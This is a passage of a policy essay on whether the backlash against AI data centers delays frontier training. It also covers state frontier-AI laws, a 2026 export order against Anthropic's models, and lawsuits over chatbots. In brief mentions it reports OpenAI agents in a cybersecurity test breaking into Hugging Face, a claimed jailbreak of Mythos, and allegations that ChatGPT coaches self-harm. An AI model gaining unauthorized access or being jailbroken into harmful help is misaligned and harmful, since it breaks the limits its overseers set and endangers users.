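Heatmap counted at least $260 billion in canceled projects in the first nine months of 2026. If developers had planned to spend that over four years, which is a guess, the backlash removed about $65 billion a year. Epoch expected total investment in AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, so the loss would be 6 or 7 percent, and the delay would be about three weeks if developers replaced none of the canceled projects. A second year of cancellations at the same pace would lengthen the delay.

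The true loss may be much smaller, because developers would never have built many of the canceled projects. McKibben's *My native intelligence considers AI data centers* cites an estimate that utilities receive five to ten times as many connection requests as there will be data centers. Other projects would have stalled anyway. Korolov's *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (2026) reported that power and other constraints were delaying more projects than moratoria were.

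But the delay of less than two days assumes that developers replace blocked capacity immediately, which they can't do. Suppose opponents keep blocking 5 percent of new capacity and developers replace all of it elsewhere a year late. Because the industry triples in that year, the replacements coming online equal only a third of the capacity being blocked. The other two-thirds is missing at any given time, which leaves total compute 3.3 percent lower and the industry 11 days behind. If developers replace only nine-tenths of the blocked capacity, still a year late, the delay is 12 days. The time it takes to move therefore adds much more delay here than the tenth that never gets built.

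The delay could be far longer for a single developer. A company that quadruples its compute every year but loses 40% of it would fall more than four months behind, unless it could rent replacement compute. Its rivals would continue, so the world's most capable model might not be delayed.

### Checking Narayanan's estimate

Masley reports an estimate by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, that a one-year ban on data centers in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that developers build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere, which Masley calls unrealistic. If they built some of them elsewhere, the delay would be shorter.

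By the formula, Narayanan's delay of 5 to 10 hours corresponds to losing 0.06 to 0.13 percent of compute if compute triples each year. That seems low for an average state. At that growth rate, each year's additions make up two-thirds of the year-end total. If companies spread those additions evenly over the 50 states, a state that blocked its share would remove 1.3 percent of the total and delay training by four and a half days, more than ten times Narayanan's upper figure.

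Part of the difference may be that companies concentrate construction in a few states, so a typical state gets much less than a fiftieth. Some construction also takes place abroad. Another possible reason is that Narayanan's estimate is about AI progress, some of which doesn't come from adding compute. For a state like Maine, 5 to 10 hours is plausible.

Narayanan's figure is much too low for Texas, which has about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction. If Texas blocked a quarter of a year's additions and nobody replaced them, the delay would be about two months. That is an upper limit because it assumes that all new compute is American and that the ban stops sites due to open that year, whereas a ban on new permits would mostly affect sites due to open later. Still, Narayanan's figure can't be applied to every state, because a ban would matter most where developers most want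 to build.

### Singapore, Johor and Dublin

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019. Existing data centers were using about 7 percent of the city-state's electricity, and the government worried about running short of power and land. It ended the pause in January 2022 but kept rationing new capacity, and in 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four applicants.

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had about 10 megawatts of data centers in 2021. Three years later it had well over 1,000 megawatts, counting sites under construction or planned. Land and power were cheaper there, and it was close enough that customers in Singapore would barely notice the distance. Johor probably gained far more capacity than Singapore turned away.

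This is probably the best example of displacement, but the pause didn't cause all of Johor's boom. The boom came mostly after the pause ended, when demand for AI was rising everywhere and Chinese companies were looking for sites abroad. Cheap land would have attracted some of them anyway. The timing also suggests that displaced capacity can take years to reappear. By late 2024, a Johor state committee had rejected nearly 30 percent of the applications it considered, to protect local water and power.

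Dublin's limit on data centers came from the electricity grid. Ireland's energy regulator tightened the rules for connecting data centers in 2021, and the grid operator effectively stopped offering new connections around the capital, which it expected to continue until 2028. Data centers' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 18 percent in 2022 to 22 percent in 2024, because developers kept expanding sites that already had contracts. This increase doesn't show that the limit failed, since it had not yet affected the projects it was meant to stop.

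Some developers in Ireland turned to the gas network and planned to generate their own power. At the end of 2025 the regulator adopted a policy that lets new data centers connect if they provide generation or storage to match their demand.

Data centers in Singapore and Dublin mostly serve customers who want quick responses, so they need to be fairly near those customers. A training campus should be easier to move because it doesn't have to be near customers. But it needs far more electricity in one place than the sites Singapore refused, and few regions can supply that much quickly.

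### Generating power on site

Masley considers power the most important bottleneck, and a developer that can generate its own has many more places to build when a county refuses it. Land is rarely the problem. He estimates that all the data centers standing in 2028 will take up about as much space as Disney World.

Developers usually bring a gas pipeline to the site and install turbines. The turbines may power the site permanently or only until the utility completes a grid connection. xAI has used portable turbines in Memphis and Mississippi, as McKibben describes.

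Generating power on site removes one way to block a data center, but a state can still withhold the air permit for the turbines, as Texas briefly tried to do in its September pause.

### Why a national freeze is different

When one state bans data centers, compute elsewhere keeps growing at the old rate, so the industry falls behind by a fixed number of days. A freeze that stopped growth everywhere would add a day of delay every day. The formula gives the same result, since a freeze lasting *T* years removes a fraction 1 − *e^(−rT)* of the expected compute, which makes the delay exactly *T*. If compute would otherwise triple each year, two-thirds of the expected compute is missing after one year and eight-ninths after two.

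An American freeze on new data centers would not completely stop compute growth. Unless the law stopped work already under way, data centers would keep opening for a year or more. Companies could also put better chips in existing buildings. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025 while its compute quadrupled, so each watt supported about a third more compute. If companies could raise the compute in existing buildings by a third each year, a one-year freeze would delay frontier training by about nine months.

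Leading developers could postpone a slowdown by taking a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. If the world total stopped growing, doubling their share would let them keep growing at the old rate for six months, since a company that quadruples its compute every year doubles it in that time. They would have to outbid other users, which would raise prices. Chip rental prices had already risen by about 30 percent in 2026, which Epoch attributes mostly to these two companies.

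Outbidding other users won't protect the two companies for long. Epoch calculates that if they keep quadrupling their compute every year while the world's triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. By then they would have few other users left to outbid, and a shortage of new data centers would limit them directly. Blocking data centers barely affects training in 2026 but could matter much more around 2030.

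Companies' remaining option is to build abroad. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* argues that a federal moratorium would move construction to friendlier countries without stopping AI development. It cites the billions of dollars that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and a forecast that data center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts over five years.

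Those numbers make the case for displacement look weaker. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expected to have more than 10 in 2027. The whole increase forecast for the Middle East would cover a small part of that one company's plans. Building there has also become less certain. NYU Stern's *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026) names the United Arab Emirates and Maine as places where events had undercut companies' assumptions about the long-term viability of their plans. Foreign sites could absorb the data centers that one American state refuses, but they would need years to replace the whole country's growth.

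Masley expects state bans to achieve little, but he tentatively thinks a national moratorium could be good policy if combined with strict export controls, which would keep American chips from going overseas instead.

### Progress without new buildings

The calculations so far assume that AI progress comes only from more compute. Developers also improve their methods, so the same amount of compute produces a better model. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that this algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithmic progress at perhaps 60 to 80 percent of the total.

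If algorithms improved at the same pace regardless of compute, a 17-day loss of compute would set AI back by only about three to seven days. A one-year halt in compute growth would set it back by two and a half to five months.

Researchers need compute for the experiments that improve algorithms, though. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Many improvements also make a substantial difference only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new model design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. If a freeze kept training runs from growing, developers would miss some of those gains. The delay is probably between the figures that assume algorithms improve independently of compute and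 the full delay in compute.

Scarcity may also push researchers to find ways to need less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Developers with so little compute have a strong reason to use it efficiently. They can also learn from stronger models that others have already paid to develop, which the leading companies can't do.

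Even some supporters of moratoria accept that a freeze on data centers would do little to stop programmers from making existing models more capable with better tools. Programmers can write software that lets a model run commands and edit files, give it instructions for a particular job, or connect it to a program that checks its work. A small company can do this without training a new model.

A model can solve many more problems if its answers are checked and it retries the ones it got wrong. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of solving a programming problem on every attempt, and an automatic test reliably catches its failures. It would solve 75 percent of problems within two attempts and almost 88 percent within three. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model that has misunderstood a problem tends to fail at it repeatedly. Many tasks also have no reliable test.

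A moratorium would slow this kind of work somewhat, since every extra attempt uses compute. But testing a new tool takes far less compute than training a frontier model. So a moratorium might almost completely stop the growth of training runs while the products people use kept improving for some time, probably with diminishing returns.

### Taking compute from users

Research and inference each took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so if the company lost 5 percent of the total, it could maintain all of its research compute by cutting inference by 10 percent. Users would notice slower answers or tighter limits, but the next model would arrive on time.

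Shortages of computing capacity already affect customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's capacity was not keeping up with demand and that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. A shortage caused by blocked data centers could have the same effect, though opponents of data centers did not cause this one.

It is hard to predict how far a company would favor research over serving users, because users pay for the research. If the company cuts them off too often, they may switch to a competitor, and it will have less money for chips the next year. A developer with patient investors can favor research for longer than one that depends on current subscription revenue.

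Outsiders could soon see how AI companies divide their compute during a shortage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's compute allocation, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose using similar disclosures to slow AI deliberately. In their hypothetical example, a company that spends 66 percent of its compute on making models more capable cuts that to 20 percent and gives 51 percent to customers. A company that had lost a data center and wanted to protect its next model would instead move compute from customers to making models more capable.

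### What happens if investors fear bans

Blocked projects also make it harder to finance projects that opponents haven't targeted. A lender that expects more bans will want a higher interest rate or more of the developer's own money at risk. An extra percentage point on a $10 billion loan costs $100 million a year. That wouldn't stop a project whose tenant pays billions in rent, but it could stop one without a tenant. Lenders who are worried enough may refuse to lend at any rate.

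More expensive financing could cause a longer delay than the blocked sites themselves, because it slows growth everywhere. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the industry would be two months behind where it would otherwise have been after one year, and four months behind after two.

So far there is little sign that fear of bans has had such an effect. AI stocks crashed in November 2026, just after the midterm elections, and President Trump blamed the Democrats' victory. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, reject that explanation. They agree that anger over data centers helped the Democrats win, but note that AI stocks had already fallen sharply before the election. In mid-October the research firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6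 trillion in related revenue, which gave investors good reason to sell even if counties blocked no more data centers.

In August, before the crash, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's construction plans to argue that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier. That argument is weaker now that investors are less confident. Developers have to raise much larger sums each year to keep growing at the same pace, so a loss of confidence would hurt them more than if they were only maintaining what they have.

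Nobody has measured how much of any rise in borrowing costs comes from fear of bans rather than doubts about revenue. If annual growth slowed from threefold to 2.5-fold and fear of bans caused a tenth of that slowdown, that fear would put the industry about six days further behind each year.

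## Whether the backlash produces rules on frontier models

Blocked data centers usually delay frontier training by days or weeks. A law on training itself could constrain developers much more, because it would apply however many chips they had. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier developers, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. None of these measures gives anyone the power to delay or forbid a training run.

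### Disclosure, incident reports and audits

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

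The state could use SB 53 to enforce a pause only if a company had promised one. A large developer has to follow its own framework, so if it had committed there to stop training until certain safeguards were ready, the state attorney general could sue it for continuing. But the company can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024.

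The law may also not cover many of the models it was meant to regulate. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, by Kaplan's account, so they may not count as frontier models under California's definition. From 2027, the state's technology department has to recommend each year whether to change that definition.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds a new requirement, a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can embarrass a company or give regulators evidence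 against it, but an audit requirement, unlike a licensing requirement, does not make a company get permission before it starts work.

Basu (2026) describes the one-page White House accord of September 29, 2026 as deliberately light-touch (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised internal controls on their models, outside evaluators and oversight by an independent board committee. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but officials announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On December 3 the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).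 Trump's AI task force had already told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

| Rule | Takes effect | Main duties | Power over a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | None, unless a company's own framework promises a pause |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | None |
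| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | None |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Internal controls, outside auditors, board review | None, and no penalties |

The federal government also tests some models before release, under an executive order from early June. The testing is voluntary, and the order expressly avoids licensing. Outsiders can't easily judge how demanding the tests are. On September 9 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework behind them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

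### Who brought the rules about

California came closest to regulating training in 2024, before the backlash. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training a model, to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Much of the industry opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then turned to a group of academics, who favored transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection in a 2025 report. SB 53 contains all three, and Anthropic endorsed it before Newsom signed it in September 2025.

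Public anger over data centers can't explain SB 53. In August 2025, respondents to Heatmap's poll were still almost evenly divided about having a data center near their homes. Experts and legislators wrote SB 53, and the industry's objections to the earlier bill did a lot to limit the law.

New York's law also became weaker after the legislature passed it. The version passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought the text close to California's and removed the ban, which was the only clause that could have kept a model off the market. This happened even though opposition to data centers was already growing.

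Illinois is the most likely case of public influence. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, the same month Hochul ordered her pause. By then, legislators everywhere knew that AI was unpopular. But Illinois was also following two states that had passed similar laws, and it might have passed its own without the backlash.

The accord followed a run of security failures. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball attributes the pressure for safety measures partly to incidents like this one and partly to calls to slow down from developers, most vocally Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The midterms, five weeks away, also gave Trump a reason to look active. But the accord's terms deal with models gaining unauthorized access to computer systems and don't address voters' complaints about electricity,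 water and jobs.

### The order that shut down Fable and Mythos

Masley is right in substance that the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable and Mythos models over their cybersecurity capabilities, though the order restricted only foreign access. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were under export controls, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic would need a license to make them available outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. The company decided it could comply only by shutting out every customer, including Americans.

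An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, meaning get it to ignore its safety restrictions. Before issuing its order, the government asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

The restrictions didn't last long. On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). On June 30 Anthropic announced Fable's return, after what Lutnick described as two weeks of work to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

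One letter made a leading model unavailable to all its users for 18 days, which no moratorium or state law had done. Security officials drove the decision, and no vote, hearing or protest preceded it. Politics may have contributed, since the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic and the company was in an ongoing dispute with the administration. But the public had no part in imposing the order and couldn't have kept it in place.

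The order was also a limit on deployment. Anthropic could still train its next model, and its competitors could keep selling theirs. But the ban on access by "any foreign national", read literally, would have barred Anthropic's own foreign researchers from the two models, which could have slowed the company's research if the ban had lasted for months.

Export law therefore gives the executive branch a veto that voters can influence only by electing a different president. A president elected in 2028 on a promise to restrain AI companies could use it to meet that public demand. In 2026 the administration holding the veto did "not want to hurt the industry", the official told Axios.

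### Do data center bans use up the demand for regulation?

Masley worries that bans on data centers make rules on models less likely. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Most voters pay little attention to AI policy and mainly want to see a politician do something about it.
2. A moratorium meets that demand. It even looks like the toughest position available, while regulating models can look friendly to big technology companies.
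3. A politician who has backed a moratorium has already collected the credit, so a bill on frontier models becomes a second AI bill that seems unnecessary.
4. Anything short of a national moratorium barely slows frontier training. The public has then spent its influence on something that does little for safety.

He adds that the campaign against data centers encourages people to think AI is wasteful and useless. People who believe this have little reason to worry about how powerful AI could become. Restrictions might reinforce the belief by making the best models more expensive, so that fewer people see what those models can do.

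Masley holds this view tentatively. He says he really doesn't know the effect on voters, and he allows that the public could get both moratoria and serious rules on models.

Brookings makes a milder argument, mostly about the data centers themselves. It warns that moratoria may quiet local resistance for a while without producing lasting oversight, and wants governments to use a moratorium to gather data and negotiate with companies. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* is closer to Masley's position. It calls blocking data centers "a tempting shortcut" that avoids the harder job of building democratic control over AI, and predicts that a moratorium would concentrate wealth further. Neither argument depends on Masley's third premise, that a voter who gets a moratorium stops asking for more.

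That premise is the weakest of the four. Voters sometimes stop campaigning after they win a fight, but they also learn that they can win. Environmental campaigns of the 1970s kept making demands after their first successful laws. Masley's own reading of the polls, that people object to data centers for reasons that have little to do with AI, also makes the crowding out less plausible. If a town opposes a data center because of its water use, a ban resolves the complaint about water but doesn't change what the town thinks about AI models.

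### Or do they lead to stronger limits?

In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders share some of Masley's fears but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They suggest that data centers may give people their only tangible way to register their anger about AI. They say opposing one should be "just a starting point", and that people who organize against a data center can go on to demand state regulation, taxes on AI computation and limits on corporate power.

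For the backlash to produce rules on frontier models, local groups would have to outlast their zoning fights and then take an interest in training and model safety, which few of them have mentioned so far. Politicians would also have to conclude that restricting AI, and not just opposing data centers, wins elections. Supporters of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill want to shorten this process by freezing data center construction until Congress passes an AI law, which would make the companies want one too.

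Schneier and Sanders identify a danger in their own strategy. They suspect that AI companies can tolerate losing many data center proposals and would rather argue about construction than about how their products affect medicine, teaching or law. The building boom could also end by itself if smaller models running on people's phones and computers replace much of what data centers do. A movement organized only around data centers would then lose its target while AI kept spreading.

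They also want different rules from the ones Masley has in mind. They see the wealth and power of AI companies as the greatest danger, and they consider much of the talk of catastrophic risk to be marketing. So the backlash could produce the stronger regulation they hope for without restricting frontier training. A tax on AI computation would make training more expensive, but they might never call for an audit or a shutdown rule for dangerous models.

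### What the states did in 2026

States that paused construction should be less likely to regulate frontier developers if bans crowd out rules on models, and more likely to if bans lead to such rules.

| State | Law on frontier developers | Statewide data center pause |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Signed December 2025 | Ordered July 2026 |
| California | Signed September 2025 | None |
| Illinois | Signed July 2026 | None |
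| Texas | None | Ordered August 2026, extended to environmental permits in September |
| Maine | None | Passed by the legislature, then vetoed |
| Pennsylvania | None | None, but new requirements for developers |

New York shows that a state can both regulate developers and pause permits. It doesn't show that one led to the other, because the law on developers came first and the governor had weakened it seven months before she paused permits. The overlap is also unsurprising. If three laws on developers and two pauses were distributed at random among the 50 states, at least one state would have both about 12 percent of the time, and New York regulates more than most states anyway.

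Texas is weak evidence of crowding out. Its governor paused data centers and the state has no law on frontier developers, but the Texas Legislature held no regular session in 2026, so it had little opportunity to pass one after the pause. California and Illinois fit neither theory well, since they regulated developers without a statewide pause, and Illinois did so while its towns were preparing to vote on data centers.

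The candidates' promises support Masley somewhat better. None of Hinojosa's conditions for ending a moratorium in Texas mentions AI models. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro had boasted of a $20 billion Amazon investment, but when he faced a Republican opponent who campaigned on halting data centers, he signed an order with strict new requirements, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported. The order covers energy costs, jobs, the environment and communities' say over construction. In Wisconsin, a Republican candidate for governor attacked his opponent for suggesting that the state could become an AI data hub. All three candidates were competing over data centers, as Masley's second premise predicts.

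His third premise also requires evidence that a bill on frontier models failed because voters or legislators thought a moratorium was enough, and none of the six states offers a clear example. The other side lacks evidence too, because no group that began by fighting a data center has clearly won a rule on frontier training. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, wants both a local moratorium and federal regulation of the industry, according to Ruddock, but he hasn't yet had a chance to vote for either.

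Between Annenberg's two national surveys in 2026, demand for more AI regulation barely changed, while opposition to local data centers rose. That counts slightly against both theories. But few respondents lived under a moratorium, so the surveys can't show what people want after they get one.

The companies' behavior casts doubt on the idea of using data centers as leverage. Axios found AI executives in a panic about local opposition, although Masley thinks the companies barely bother to fight it and simply go elsewhere. Meta announced a $1 billion fund that would benefit teachers, police and fire departments in places where it has or plans data centers, and OpenAI courted state and local officials. So the opposition does worry them, but they have tried to reduce it by offering local money and jobs, not limits on their models.

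The 2027 legislative sessions should provide a much better test. Ruddock reported that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine had called for pauses, and Hinojosa has promised one in Texas. If legislators in those states pass protections on water and electricity but not bills on frontier developers, Masley's fear will look better founded. If the local groups turn out to support bills on frontier developers, Schneier and Sanders will have an example to support their view. So far, the two kinds of regulation seem to have developed mostly separately, with experts and legislators pushing for rules on frontier developers and residents pushing for protections on water and electricity.

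### What the super PACs bought

AI companies and their investors tried to influence these choices with money. Super PACs are political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The biggest pro-AI super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its major donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. It supports a single national AI policy instead of varying state laws. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation and is separate from the polling firm Public First.

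Leading the Future's network spent millions of dollars on races from South Carolina to Arizona but had little to show for it the morning after the election, according to Ruddock. An affiliate, Build American AI, concentrated on Ohio, where the investigative site DeSmog counted at least $2.54 million in television spending. Ohio towns later passed restrictions on data centers by large margins.

Groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI also spent millions in a Democratic congressional primary in New York, for and against candidates associated with AI safety. Schneier and Sanders think both companies gain from the argument over AI safety because it makes their products seem powerful enough to be the world's most important problem. This explains the companies' publicity better than it explains their spending, since marketing alone would give them little reason to fund opposite sides of a dispute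 over which government should regulate them.

The money may still influence rules for models, despite the poor result in November. Culpepper's work suggests that companies do worst when voters care about an issue. By November voters cared a great deal about data centers, but few voters follow the details of incident reports or audits. A legislator can help a donor on those details at little risk, and may avoid a fight with a rich super PAC even if its candidates usually lose.

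### Whether Washington will override state AI laws

State laws on frontier developers would matter much less if Congress overrode them, which it has repeatedly tried to do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes how Republicans revived the idea that November. They again failed to pass it. Trump's order in December 2025 then set up the task force to sue states over their AI laws.

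The most serious attempt in 2026 came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft, released on June 4, would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) notes that the draft would also have extended a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information until 2035.

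In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced federal audits twice a year, twice as often as Illinois will require. The draft would therefore have strengthened one part of frontier regulation while suspending the laws that contain the rest. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates objected to it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call reported that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

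By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). At the end of that month, Duball described Congress as at an impasse and Trump as opposed to federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the proposals in an earlier House report on AI were obsolete because the technology had changed. Meanwhile, states have kept legislating, mostly on narrower matters such as chatbots.

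The state laws therefore still stood in early December 2026. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move against them since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's AI laws. An executive order alone can't, but an agency sometimes can if Congress has given it the authority, and a court could strike down a particular law. The administration can also pressure states through lawsuits and conditions on federal grants.

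Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the Democrats' victory could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Trump can veto such a standard until January 2029, so Democrats may have to offer him preemption of state laws in return. The backlash has given them little reason to refuse if the deal preserves local control of data centers. In his order, Trump has already told his advisers to leave most state laws on data center infrastructure alone, but he did not give similar protection to state laws on frontier models.

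## What opposition does to consumer products

A state that can't stop OpenAI from training a model can still regulate how the company serves a 14-year-old ChatGPT user who lives there. In most cases so far, companies have responded to such pressure by changing a feature or barring one group of users, and have kept selling everything else.

| Channel | Case | What changed | What set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
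| Chatbot law | California's SB 243 | Features, mostly for minors | Suicides of teenagers |
| Private lawsuits | Character.AI | An age group lost open-ended chat | Suicides of teenagers |
| Product ban | EU ban on nudification apps | A whole product | Fake nude images of real people |
| State lawsuits | Eight states against OpenAI | Nothing yet | Harm to users, and rogue AI agents |
| School ban | New York City, 2023 | Access on school networks, for four months | Fear of cheating |
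| Safety regulator | California's order to Waymo | A place (freeways) | Cars entering construction zones |
| Refusal to legalize | Robotaxis in New York State | A place | Lack of support in the legislature |
| Boycott | QuitGPT | Terms of a Pentagon contract | The contract and political donations |

### Chatbots and children

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which maintain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is software if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law doesn't take chatbots off the market. Governor Newsom vetoed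 a stricter bill the same day he signed this one because he feared it would in effect ban the products for minors.

Lawsuits pushed companies to change their products more than laws did. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18 in November 2025, about a year after the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself sued the company. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week after the parents of a 16-year-old sued it in August 2025. A year later it launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual chats. The watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of those protections don't work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

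These changes followed particular deaths and had much less to do with the general rise in hostility to AI. After a death, a court has someone to compensate, chat logs to read and a fault the company can fix. People who simply dislike AI can't offer a judge any of these. Public feeling probably matters more afterward, when legislators decide whether to turn one family's complaint into a rule for every company.

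### A ban on one product, and a delay for many

The European Union has gone further and banned a whole product. Its AI Act has prohibited nudification apps, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes, since December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The apps' makers may be anonymous and outside Europe, so the ban will depend heavily on app stores and payment companies refusing to deal with them.

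A general image generator can comply by blocking certain requests. In January 2026, people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to undress real people in photos, including children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. xAI then restricted Grok's editing of pictures of real people, and both countries restored access within about a month.

The EU added the ban through an amendment that also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties cover AI in areas such as hiring and credit and would affect far more businesses than the ban does. Culpepper's work on business power would predict this combination, since the public cared about fake nudes and hardly anyone outside the industry followed the deadlines.

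### The states' suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that its chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, and that the company misled people about its safety. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023. Florida had sued OpenAI in June and British Columbia in September. California sued in November over the break-in at Hugging Face, the Los Angeles Times reported.

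OpenAI released ChatGPT's teen version two months before the eight suits, so they can't have prompted it. Earlier suits may have been part of the reason OpenAI built it. Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may date from before the teen version's release.

Meta's settlement suggests how these cases might end. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state. Both services stayed open to teenagers and adults. The same sum would be more than a third of OpenAI's annual revenue at its October rate, but eight states are unlikely to win as much as nearly fifty did.

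Some of the states' demands have little to do with chatbots. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they would restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. No state law on frontier developers gives anyone the power to impose that restriction, but a court order would impose it. The states are unlikely to win one, because consumer protection laws deal with how a company treats its customers, and a judge would have to accept that research on unreleased models injures them. Idaho tries to make that connection in its complaint by listing "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the harms to the public. If a judge agreed, or OpenAI accepted a weaker restriction in a settlement, it would be the first time that anger about a consumer product had limited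 frontier training.

The effects of public anger are harder to separate here from those of particular tragedies. The evidence in the lawsuits comes from the deaths and the July break-in. But voters elect the attorneys general in all eight states, and suing an unpopular company helps them politically, so public opinion probably influenced who sued and when.

### Schools

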